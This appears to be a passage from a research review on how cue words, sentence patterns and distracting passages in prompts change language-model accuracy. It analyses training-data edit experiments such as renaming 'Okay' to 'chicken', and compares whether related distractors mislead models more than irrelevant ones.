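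Some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below the uncued model, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Interrupting the model isn't enough either, since accuracy was between 33 and 47 per cent when Wang and colleagues put a random token after the blank line. Each half of the cue worked nearly as well alone, with accuracy of 77 per cent for the blank line and 75 for "Okay". The halves are not really separate, though, because the model followed the blank line with "Okay" 95 per cent of the time.

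The opening also accounts for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning in this setting. A version of Olmo-3-7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' own training run, the probability of the two-token opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The base model scored 78 per cent when it continued openings written by the trained model, but the trained model scored only 44 per cent when it continued the base model's openings. The result may not carry over to commercial assistants, because they go through several stages of post-training.

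### Turning "chicken" into a cue

None of this explains why "Okay" works. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. But this is a correlation, and "Okay" is also a natural way to start on a problem. Wang and colleagues therefore went back to the checkpoint at the end of the main stage of pretraining and repeated part of mid-training on three 10-billion-token versions of the same text. The first was the original. The second replaced every "okay" with "chicken". The third made the same replacement but also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short question-and-answer pairs. The starting checkpoint, document order and random seed were the same for all three.

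The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent. Each opening word followed the full stop and blank line.

| Opening | Original text | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, with "Okay" before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Alright | 30.9 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

All these scores are lower than those of the released model, which had ten times as much mid-training. After training on the original text, opening with "Chicken" hurt the model's performance. Given an expression to factorise, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. After training on the renamed text, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and got the answer right. The word's meaning doesn't suit the start of a solution, so the pairing in the training data must have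 produced the effect.

Elsewhere, the retrained model still used "chicken" in its ordinary sense, completing "A chicken is a" with "bird". But given "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", it added a comma and described someone going to get a coat, as if the word were "Okay".

The edit also raised accuracy with no supplied opening by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues don't know why, though they note that the retrained models began more responses with a solution. Because of this general rise, the increase from 2.4 to 37.2 overstates how much the renaming helped "Chicken" in particular. A fairer comparison is with the uncued score in the same column, and by that measure "Chicken" went from 11 points below to 14 points above.

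Each column also comes from a single training run, and the published error ranges cover only variation between sampled responses, so the replications matter more. Renaming raised "Chicken" from 18 to 77 per cent over the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues renamed "alright" to "duck", and "Duck" rose from 5 to 35 per cent.

They also repeated the edit on SmolLM3-3B, another open model, with much smaller changes to the text. They changed only the "Okay" at the start of traces and of paragraphs inside them, about 1,500 places in 1.7 million documents. "Chicken" rose from 1 to 12 per cent, while "Okay" scored 19 per cent. When they increased the traces from 0.55 to 10 per cent of the training tokens, "Chicken" reached 26 per cent and matched "Okay". A small number of consistent pairings was enough to create a cue, and more pairings made it stronger.

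### Deleting a pairing and replacing it

"Okay" still worked as a cue after renaming removed it from the mid-training text, contrary to the simplest version of the association view. Renaming lowered the probability that the model would produce "Okay" by itself after the blank line from 0.15 to about 1 in 2 million. Yet when Wang and colleagues supplied the word, the model still went on to reason, and its accuracy was 38 per cent. A test of only the model's unprompted output would have missed this effect.

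This is probably because "Okay" was already a useful opening before mid-training. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model usually continued it with "so I'm not sure", which is how people begin when they think aloud. The deletion removed later training data that reinforced this association, without training the model on anything that contradicted it.

Pairing "Okay" with questions in the training data did contradict the word's old association. The model then followed "Okay" with a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent. Even so, the old association survived in another context. SmolLM3's traces begin after a special marker. After the corresponding edit to its training data, accuracy was 2 per cent when "Okay" followed a blank line but 25 per cent when it followed the marker.

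The effect of "Hmm" is hard to explain only by how often the word opens a trace. It opens 13 of about 149,000 traces, compared with roughly 123,000 for "Okay", but the two words worked equally well. Before mid-training, the model already continued both in much the same way. Perhaps it learned that traces follow hesitant words of this kind, so what it learned about "Okay" also applied to "Hmm". If so, counting only the exact word would miss part of the training data's influence. "Chicken" had no similar words that opened traces, so it had to be paired with traces itself.

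### Where the cue fails

Supplying "Okay" helped only near the start of a response. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy was 38 per cent without the word. It rose to between 69 and 71 per cent when they inserted "Okay" at the beginning of the first or second paragraph, but fell to between 23 and 30 per cent when they inserted it at the beginning of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph.

The model's internal vectors showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the vectors in each response with about 48,000 from training documents, and measured what share of the nearest ones came from reasoning traces. "Okay" raised that share wherever they put it, but the increase lasted only when the word came early. The text before a cue seems to limit its effect, much as a related word had less influence on BERT when the rest of the sentence already determined the answer. The comparison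 can't show whether the changes in the vectors cause the change in accuracy.

None of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B worked well. With the same prompt as Olmo, it scored 0.5 per cent without a cue and 2 per cent with the blank line and "Okay". The scoring program could find no answer in 94 per cent of the uncued responses, so this prompt is a poor test of the model's mathematical ability. A prompt with four worked examples raised the uncued score to 19 per cent, but adding "Okay" to that prompt lowered the score to 15. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without help, also scored 3 points lower with "Okay".

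Wang and colleagues suggest that models respond differently because their training data contained different amounts and kinds of reasoning text. That would fit the edits to Olmo and SmolLM3, whose data contained many traces with similar openings. It remains a guess for Llama, since nobody has retrained it with such traces added. A model may also lack an effective opening because it can't solve the problems.

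### A nonsense instruction in the prompt

In these experiments, "Okay" helps when it comes at the start of the response, where the model might have written it anyway, rather than in the prompt. A base model receives the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens, so the same learning could make words in either place affect the output. But the start of a response strongly determines what kind of text comes next, and a sentence earlier in the prompt may have much less influence.

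In one test of the prompt itself, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10 billion tokens and repeated mid-training. They then put "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" at the top of the prompt, without supplying an opening for the model's answer. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Original text, "step by step" | Original text, "duck duck goose" | Edited text, "step by step" | Edited text, "duck duck goose" |
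|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| School arithmetic | 9.5 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| Programming | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.9 | 24.2 |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase did at least as well as the real instruction on all three tests. The effect is much smaller than for "Chicken", and all the mathematics scores are low. Part of the rise on MATH-500 may again be a side effect of the edit, since "step by step" also gained nearly 3 points even though it no longer appeared in the mid-training text. The change in the gap between the two instructions is more informative, as "duck duck goose" went from 6 points worse than "step by step" to about 2 points better.

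The experiment doesn't clearly show whether instructions work by association or by meaning. The edited text used "duck duck goose" wherever writers had meant "step by step", and on the distributional hypothesis, a phrase gets its meaning from the contexts it appears in. A person who read enough of that text would also learn to take "Think duck duck goose" as a request for a careful solution. The edit does show that the phrase needs no prior connection with careful work to serve as an instruction, and that a fairly short stretch of late training can supply one.

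The result also doesn't explain why remarks about zoning worked as well as instructions on the models tested in 2021, because nothing suggests that text about zoning came before inference problems in their training data.

The edits so far also provide little evidence about cues that push a model towards a particular wrong answer. "Okay" before questions comes closest to a misleading cue, but it makes the model abandon the problem and doesn't favour one answer over another. A direct test would edit training text that links a cue to an answer. For example, a researcher could change passages about Sydney's opera house so that they place it in Canberra, retrain the model, and mention opera before asking for Australia's capital. If the association view is right, the retrained model should be pulled less towards "Sydney". There would be no reason to expect a change if the cue worked only through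 copying words from the prompt, since neither city appears in the cue.

In the case studies in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni and colleagues edited pretraining documents. One study broke up pairings such as "France" and "Paris", and another swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions. The results support earlier findings that co-occurrence influences factual recall and gender bias, but the edited documents didn't fully account for either. One difficulty is finding the right documents, because "Paris" and "France" can appear together in a document that doesn't identify the capital, and other documents can convey the fact in different words.

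### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Training text can also link a topic with a grammatical pattern instead of a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". When they replaced every word except "Paris" but kept the same sequence of parts of speech, to get "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the model still answered "France".

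To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. The facts covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's author, in four subject areas. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, with wording that gave no hint of the subject area. One sentence for countries was "*place* is generally understood to have a fundamental association with *country*". They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on this set, then tested each fact in its own pattern and in a pattern from another subject area.

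They also varied the words, using synonyms in one version, antonyms in another, and random words of the same parts of speech in a third. A paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the pattern. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' share of correct answers, first in the fact's own pattern and then in the other pattern.

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
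| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy at every size. The drop was about as large in the base models, at 0.45 to 0.57 with the training wording, so earlier instruction tuning did not reduce it.

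The wrong answers show that the models had learned to treat a sentence's pattern as a label for the kind of answer wanted. A model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when the sentence used the pattern for countries, and with "province" when it used the pattern that had always gone with a thing's type. The pattern fits the definition of a spurious cue, because its link to the kind of answer was an arbitrary one that the researchers had built into the data. But the neutral wording had left the models nothing else to go by. The scoring counted "province" as a mistake, although it is a sensible completion of a sentence that calls only for something associated with Catalonia.

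The antonym results give less support than they seem to for Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that syntax can override meaning. The models scored 0.90 or more when words were replaced with antonyms, but the paper's example for countries says that a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment means being attached, so the two changes nearly cancel out in this example. Even a prompt that clearly denied the connection would have no obvious right answer, and the country might still be the most probable word.

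Random words are a better test of whether the pattern is enough by itself, and the models scored at most 0.28 on them. The pattern strongly influenced answers to fluent sentences, but it was not enough when the words made no sense. Zewe reports in MIT News that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but that describes the Paris example better than the controlled experiment.

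Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models, using prompts from the Flan instruction data. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 when prompts from the matching group were reworded with synonyms and 0.48 when prompts from the other groups were reworded the same way. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

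These drops are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones because the researchers didn't know exactly which patterns each model had seen with each item. Instead, they counted a prompt as matching an item if the model answered correctly under it, and as not matching if the model answered wrongly. Close rewordings of a prompt that worked will usually do better than rewordings of one that failed, whatever the reason for the original failure. A link between pattern and subject would produce the drop, but so would almost any stable sensitivity to wording. The evidence for GPT-4o and Llama-4 is even less certain because, as Shaib and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models trained on Flan.

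The controlled experiment is also about fine-tuning. The models went through the synthetic set three times after pretraining on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, in which many patterns occur with every subject. The experiment shows that a model readily learns such a link when the data offers nothing better, but not how strongly pretraining creates similar links. The mid-training edits by Wang and colleagues are more relevant to that question, but they did not change the main pretraining stage, which had already made "Okay" effective.

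### Trying to remove an association after pretraining

If pretraining has taught a model unwanted associations, later training might remove them. Gui and Ji (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, using PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The problems come in three versions: one agrees with common sense, another swaps terms to make the statements unlikely, and the last replaces the terms with random strings such as "xvua". The logic is equally valid in all three, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

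GPT-4o scored 85 per cent on the common-sense version, 67 on the unlikely one and 78 on the random strings. Familiar words in unfamiliar combinations lowered its score more than meaningless strings did, as one would expect if the model relied on its existing associations with those words. Its score on the unlikely version rose to 80 when it reasoned in steps before answering.

The proposed remedy replaces the events or terms in each problem with randomly chosen capital letters. GPT-4o-mini finds them and substitutes placeholders, which a program then turns into letters. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trains on these versions, and each new problem at test time goes through the same replacement. Because the letters change from problem to problem, the model can't learn to connect any of them with an answer.

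The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent, when it trained to give only the final answer.

| Training | Common sense | Unlikely | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original words | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| 100 examples, letters | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| 90% of the data, original words | 100 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

With the original words, more training didn't help on the unlikely version. The model learned to answer the common-sense problems perfectly, perhaps partly by judging whether the conclusion sounded true. Using letters instead closed most of the gap, but with little training data, accuracy on the common-sense version was almost 11 points lower. Gui and Ji describe the losses on that version as consistently within 3 per cent, but their figures for 100 and 200 examples show larger losses.

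The results on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, are less clear. GPT-4o showed no gap between likely and unlikely statements, so there was no obvious bias to remove. When the small model trained on 100 worked solutions, using letters raised its accuracy by about 9 points on the unlikely version and 8 on the common-sense one, which looks like a general benefit from simpler problems. When it trained on 90 per cent of the data, the advantage on the unlikely version disappeared.

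It's also uncertain how much of the original gap came from pretraining. Training on common-sense problems could have taught Qwen2.5-3B to favour plausible conclusions. The GPT results suggest that such a preference exists before this training, but they come from other models, which had also been through post-training.

The bigger limitation is that the trained model is tested on problems without the familiar words. Its score may improve because the association has weakened, or because nothing in the problem can trigger it any more. Training the model on letters and then testing it on the unlikely problems with their original words would distinguish these explanations. The results for "Okay" are a reason to expect the second explanation, because keeping that word out of 10 billion tokens of further training left its effect intact, and the effect changed only when new text paired the word with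 something else.

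## Whether related cues mislead more than irrelevant ones

If cues mislead through word associations, a cue about the question's subject should do more harm than an irrelevant one. The copying explanation often predicts the same result, because related cues can contain the wrong answer. Comparing related and irrelevant cues therefore helps distinguish the two explanations only if the experimenter also controls whether the wrong answer appears in the prompt.

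### What each explanation predicts

Take a question with a right answer *T* and a wrong answer *X*, and a cue *c* that doesn't contain *T*. A simple formula combines the two explanations:

change in the log odds of X against T = bn + k [PMI(c, X) − PMI(c, T)].

Here *n* is 1 if the cue contains *X* and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the boost from copying, and *k* is the weight the model gives to associations between different words. *k* is 0 if only copying matters, and *b* is 0 if only association matters. The table applies the formula to the question about the capital of Australia, with "Sydney" as the wrong answer.

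| Cue | Association alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Related, without the wrong answer: "The opera opens tonight" | Towards "Sydney" | No change |
| Related, with the wrong answer: "Sydney has an opera house" | Towards "Sydney" | Towards "Sydney" |
| Irrelevant: "The bread is on the table" | No change | No change |
| Random words, with the wrong answer: "tin slowly Sydney under bread" | No change | Towards "Sydney" |

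The entrainment study showed that copying can still make related cues more harmful. Copying boosts related and irrelevant words by similar amounts, but the related words start out closer in likelihood to the right answer.

Neither explanation predicts that the remark about bread will have any effect. But Kukreja and colleagues found that added text of any kind can take attention away from the question, so an irrelevant cue might lower accuracy slightly overall, and more so as the amount of text grows. The two main explanations differ most clearly over related cues that don't contain the wrong answer, because only association predicts that such cues will push the model towards that answer.

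### One related fact or several unrelated ones

Pandia and Ettinger (2021) included cues of this kind in *Sorting through the noise*. They gave eight base models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families short texts such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is". All eight models gave "Paris" a higher probability than the other capitals on a list. They then added up to three more facts, about Sebastian or about other people, and checked whether the models still ranked the right word first. Their 40,928 items also covered professions and the goods they sell, monuments and their countries, and sports and their ways of scoring.

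A single related fact, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia", sharply reduced accuracy. Adding more related facts lowered it little further, and a couple of models improved. With unrelated facts, such as "Rowan drives a car", accuracy stayed very high, declining gradually as more were added.

The accuracy measure exaggerates this contrast, because it compares the right word only with others from the same list, and driving a car doesn't suggest any capital. Pandia and Ettinger therefore also calculated

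P(right word | text with added facts) / P(right word | original text).

This ratio fell sharply with the first related fact and then changed little, while unrelated facts lowered it steadily. Simple competition between capitals could explain much of the pattern for related facts. If every rival capital were as probable as "Paris", the share of "Paris" would fall to 1/2 with one rival, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, so the first rival would cause the largest drop. The steady decline with unrelated facts is more like a general loss of attention.

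The related facts named either a rival capital or only its country. "Rowan lives in Jakarta" puts the wrong answer in the prompt, where the model can copy it. With "Rowan lives in Indonesia", the model has to get to "Jakarta" through a link it has already learned. The two versions had largely similar effects, so copying can't be the only cause. Post-training can't be the cause either, since these are base models.

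Word order also mattered. When the question was about a person mentioned after the related distractor, the sudden drop disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2. But it remained when the distractor came between the person's name and the relevant fact. Pandia and Ettinger suggest that models mainly link a name with the words that follow it. In its simple form, neither explanation predicts this, since co-occurrence counts and copying boosts don't depend on whose home the sentence describes.

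### Passages that contain the same wrong answer

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the wrong answer in every cue and vary only how closely the cue connects it with the question. In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this. They first asked models factual questions without added text and recorded the answers. They then repeated each question with a passage and three options: the model's earlier answer, a wrong answer and "I'm not sure".

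One question asked where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, with Baltimore as the wrong answer. All three passages mentioned Baltimore. The unrelated passage was about another man, who lived there. The partially related passage put a paragraph about Erving next to a paragraph about Baltimore. The related passage, written by GPT-4 Turbo, connected Erving with the city, for example through a memorable game he played there, without saying whether he was born there.

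These are the results on PopQA, one of two question sets, in per cent.

| Model | Switched to the wrong answer: unrelated | Partially related | Related | Chose "I'm not sure": unrelated | Partially related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 74.2 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
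| Llama 2 7B | 72.2 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All four models switched more often after related passages than after unrelated ones. This difference would not have arisen if the models had favored "Baltimore" only because it appeared in the passage. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, almost all of the increase came between the partially related and related passages. Mentioning Erving and Baltimore together had little effect on these models until a sentence connected them. This suggests that the models responded to the passage's claim as well as its words.

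However, the switching rates partly reflect how often the models gave a definite answer at all. After unrelated passages, GPT-3.5 and Gemini usually chose "I'm not sure". Wu and colleagues examined 73 such replies from GPT-3.5 and found that 57 gave the passage's lack of details about the question as the reason. In those replies, GPT-3.5 identified the text as irrelevant but didn't use its own knowledge to answer. After related passages, it chose both the wrong answer and its own answer more often. If the three options account for all the replies, GPT-3.5 kept its own answer on 22 per cent of questions after an unrelated passage and 49 per cent after a related one.

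The comparison is fairer without the "I'm not sure" replies. Among the remaining replies, the wrong answer's share rose from 9 per cent with unrelated passages to 17 per cent with related ones for GPT-4 Turbo, from 20 to 31 for GPT-3.5 and from 76 to 84 for Llama 2. For Gemini it fell slightly, from 21 to 19. Related passages therefore still look more misleading for three of the four models, but for GPT-3.5 the effect is smaller than the raw rates suggest, and for Gemini it is absent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness, because the related passages were written by a model prompted to mislead and the unrelated ones came from Wikipedia.

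### Misleading keywords and a missing base rate

*Chaos with Keywords* (RRV, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. In it, five post-trained models wrote factual statements from keywords that didn't belong together, such as "Lionel Messi, 2014 FIFA World Cup, Golden Boot". Messi didn't win that award, but the models wrote that he had. Across 500 sets of misleading keywords, the share of true statements ranged from 8.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B to 51.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. With 50 sets of accurate keywords, it was between 80 and 88 per cent for all five models. So the models could usually do the task, and the misleading combinations caused most of the errors.

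Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors well either. For 20 of the misleading sets, the researchers asked the models about the underlying fact directly, as in "Who won the golden boot in 2014 FIFA World Cup?" Every model answered at least 13 correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered all 20 correctly.

RRV and colleagues then sorted GPT-3.5's 243 false statements by whether the keywords shared a subject, and found that they did in 197 cases (81 per cent). The researchers suggest that related keywords activate associations from pretraining. But they sorted only the failures, and the 81 per cent can't be interpreted without knowing how many of all 500 keyword sets were related. If half were, GPT-3.5 failed on 79 per cent of the related sets and 18 per cent of the unrelated sets. If nine-tenths were, it failed on 44 per cent of the related sets and 92 per cent of the unrelated sets, which would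 reverse the conclusion.

Comparing misleading keywords with accurate ones can't fill this gap, because it shows the effect of a false combination, not of relatedness. The instruction is also a cue, because asking for a fact that contains all three keywords implies that such a fact exists. A model may therefore write a false sentence because it is complying with the request. The study is good evidence that misleading keywords do harm, but it doesn't favour either association or copying as the explanation.

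### Related but impossible answers

Copying can't be the explanation if the related word isn't in the prompt. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that base models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. One set began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The ending "guest" is possible but has little to do with the rest of the sentence, while "medication" fits the topic even though a medication can't discover anything.

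The researchers counted a model as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability. When the possible word was unrelated and the impossible word was related, every model they tested scored at or below chance, in both English and Mandarin. The models did better when the impossible word was also unrelated, such as "stamp", and when the possible word was the expected one, such as "doctor". So the models had some ability to tell possible events from impossible ones, but relatedness could outweigh it when the possible event was unusual.

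This favours association, especially since Michaelov and colleagues measured relatedness with a method based on which words occur in the same documents. Relatedness still predicted the errors after they controlled for how common the words were and how plausible people found the events. Word frequency had a larger statistical effect, so relatedness between subject and answer was only one of several influences. Ten Pythia models stayed at or below chance on this comparison throughout pretraining but improved on the others.

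The result is less direct evidence about misleading cues because "cure" and "disease" are part of the event description, not an added distraction. The sets were also small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. A base model predicts text, and in a document about disease, "medication" might be a better guess than "guest" even if the sentence makes no literal sense. The researchers added a full stop to rule out continuations such as "medication company", but a model could still expect figurative or careless writing. The experiment does show how strongly the topic influences prediction, and a related cue would mislead a model through the same influence.

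### Similar distractors in longer prompts

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent reasoning models on 11 datasets. They compared clean prompts with prompts that contained a random document, a random conversation, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The question-like passages lowered every model's average score the most, by 30 to 81 per cent of its value on clean prompts. Random documents lowered it by 8 to 64 per cent, and random conversations by 16 to 29 per cent.

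The largest drops are partly due to Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. When the prompt included question-like passages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmonic mean fell by 81 per cent, largely because its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of its 11 scores fell by 45 per cent. Results on individual tests are more informative, and six of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much they differ.

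| Test | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Question-like passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, questions that need several facts | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBQ, social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| SealQA, search questions | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
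| Survival instinct, an alignment test | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |

Text resembling the question did far more harm than unrelated text on MuSiQue and BBQ, but relatedness made little difference in science, mathematics or search. On the survival-instinct test, the random conversation did much more harm than the question-like passage. In Lee and colleagues' results, the fall on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 came from question-like passages, though they cite it as evidence that random distractors make models misbehave. Random text lowered Gemini's BBQ score by at most 10 points.

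Lee and colleagues also used an embedding model to measure how similar each distractor was to its question, and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the amount of text doesn't explain the extra reasoning. The researchers think the models use it to check whether similar passages are relevant. Neither association nor copying directly predicts this. But the groups mixed all three kinds of distractor, so the most similar group probably contained many of the passages written for the question. The kind of text may therefore have changed along with similarity.

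Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by choosing both kinds of distractor from existing documents. In one test, a model had to find a contract clause among passages from other contracts. These passages were either random or the closest matches to the target. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct clause. With no distractors, GPT-5 scored 68.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.0.

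| Passages in the prompt | GPT-5, random | GPT-5, similar | Sonnet 4.5, random | Sonnet 4.5, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 73.5 | 64.4 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 60.2 | 50.6 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 29.1 | 53.6 | 40.5 |

Similar passages lowered scores more than random ones in every comparison. For GPT-5, four similar passages lowered the score about as much as 19 random ones. The researchers had removed passages known to contain a clause of the requested type, so the models weren't just finding a second valid clause. But irrelevant text can also do a lot of harm if there is enough of it. Adding 49 random passages lowered GPT-5's score by almost 28 points, and replacing them with similar ones lowered it further, but by a smaller amount.

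The same pattern was weaker in questions about scientific papers. Similar papers lowered the score more than dissimilar ones in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models, but by less than 5 points each time. These results fit the idea that irrelevant material causes a gradual loss and related material adds competition. They don't distinguish association from copying, because the similar passages share both words and subjects with the target.

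### When similar text helps or unfamiliar words hurt

The researchers' synthetic benchmark, CogLoadBench, places a target problem among other problems and varies whether they share its subject. In one case, a shared subject helps. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 200 problems of each type. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Problem type | Distractors on another subject | Distractors on the same subject |
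|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stories | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| Rules for changing letter codes | 52.3 | 21.0 |
| Chains of events with invented names | 93.8 | 97.8 |

In the third type, the model reads that one invented substance became another, then another, and has to say where the chain began. Distractors on the same subject raised accuracy in four of the five models, with the largest gain in Llama-3.1-8B, from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent. Gupta, Liu and Zou point out that the names in the question identify the relevant chain. This explains why similar distractors do no harm, but not why they help. Seeing several chains of the same sort may make it clearer to the model how to read them.

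Related cues have helped in other cases too. In the entrainment study, related sentences raised the probability of the correct currency, and in semantic priming experiments, related words made the target more probable when the sentence was open-ended. The association formula is consistent with this because a cue may be more closely associated with the right answer than with the wrong one.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, seem to show the opposite of the usual pattern. They had GPT-4o mini replace nouns in school arithmetic problems, which shouldn't change the calculation. Models' scores fell more when the new words were further from the originals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.5 per cent on the original problems, 82.0 with similar words, 78.1 with moderately distant ones and 70.7 with the most distant. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.7, 51.5, 48.0 and 44.0 on the same four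 sets.

But these problems contain no added distractors, and the replacement words don't suggest a particular wrong answer. "Similar" here means similar to the word being replaced. The result is closer to GPT-4o's difficulty with familiar words in unlikely combinations than to a failure to ignore irrelevant text. It is also seriously confounded, because the instructions for the closest level were to change only nouns, while those for the next level were to change verbs as well. Replacing "gave" with a verb of a different meaning could make a problem harder or even change the calculation.

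If the results held when only the nouns were replaced, they would suggest that familiar wording helps a model find the right procedure. That would be an effect of learned associations, but not evidence about whether related cues mislead more than irrelevant ones. Copying doesn't explain the result, since no wrong answer appears more often in the distant versions.

### Rival answers and ambiguous evidence

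Many of the harmful related cues offer the model another answer or rule. This can't fully explain the harm, because some of the harmless ones do so too. The table compares only cases in which the added material offered an alternative.

| Added material | What could separate it from the relevant material | Effect of making it more related |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's countries or capitals, in Pandia and Ettinger | A person's name | Sharp fall in accuracy |
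| Passages mentioning a wrong birthplace, in Wu and colleagues | The passage doesn't say that the person was born there | More switches to the wrong answer |
| Other arithmetic stories, in Gupta, Liu and Zou | The names and objects in the question | Accuracy falls by 8 points |
| Other letter-code rules, in the same study | Apparently nothing | Accuracy falls by 31 points |
| Other chains of invented names, in the same study | The names in the question | Accuracy rises by 4 points |

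Within CogLoadBench, the effect seems to be larger when the relevant material is harder to identify. The other chains contain many wrong starting points, but the invented names in the question belong to only one chain. The arithmetic stories are easier to mix up. In the published example, the target is about Julia's scones, and the similar distractor is about Julia's cookies.

The letter-code task may be impossible to solve when the distractors are on the same subject as the right examples. The model sees pairs such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho", where the rule is to add an exclamation mark, and must apply that rule to a new pair. Distractors on other subjects are easy to exclude because only the right examples concern places. If all the examples concern places but follow different rules, nothing in the published template appears to show which rule applies. A model that picked one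 of the five sets of examples at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, and the average score was 21 per cent. The largest effect of similarity in the benchmark may therefore come from an ambiguous question rather than a weakness in the models.

Pandia and Ettinger's results don't fit this account as well, since a person's name was enough to identify the relevant fact. The models from 2021 and earlier may not have used the name reliably, which would make them depend more on the associations between countries and capitals. In Wu and colleagues' study, the models had to avoid treating playing in Baltimore as evidence of being born there. A person told to use the supplied information might also take such a passage as a hint.

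Wu and colleagues found that the same passages misled models more often when the question listed the wrong answer as an option. They gave each model three related passages and one containing its own earlier answer, then varied the form of the question. On PopQA, Llama 2 switched to the wrong answer on 42.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but on only 14.1 per cent when it had to write its own answer. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 5.5 and 2.7 per cent. Both models also switched less often on the second question set when they wrote their own answers. The multiple-choice format used in the main experiment therefore probably made related passages look more harmful than they would be in ordinary use.

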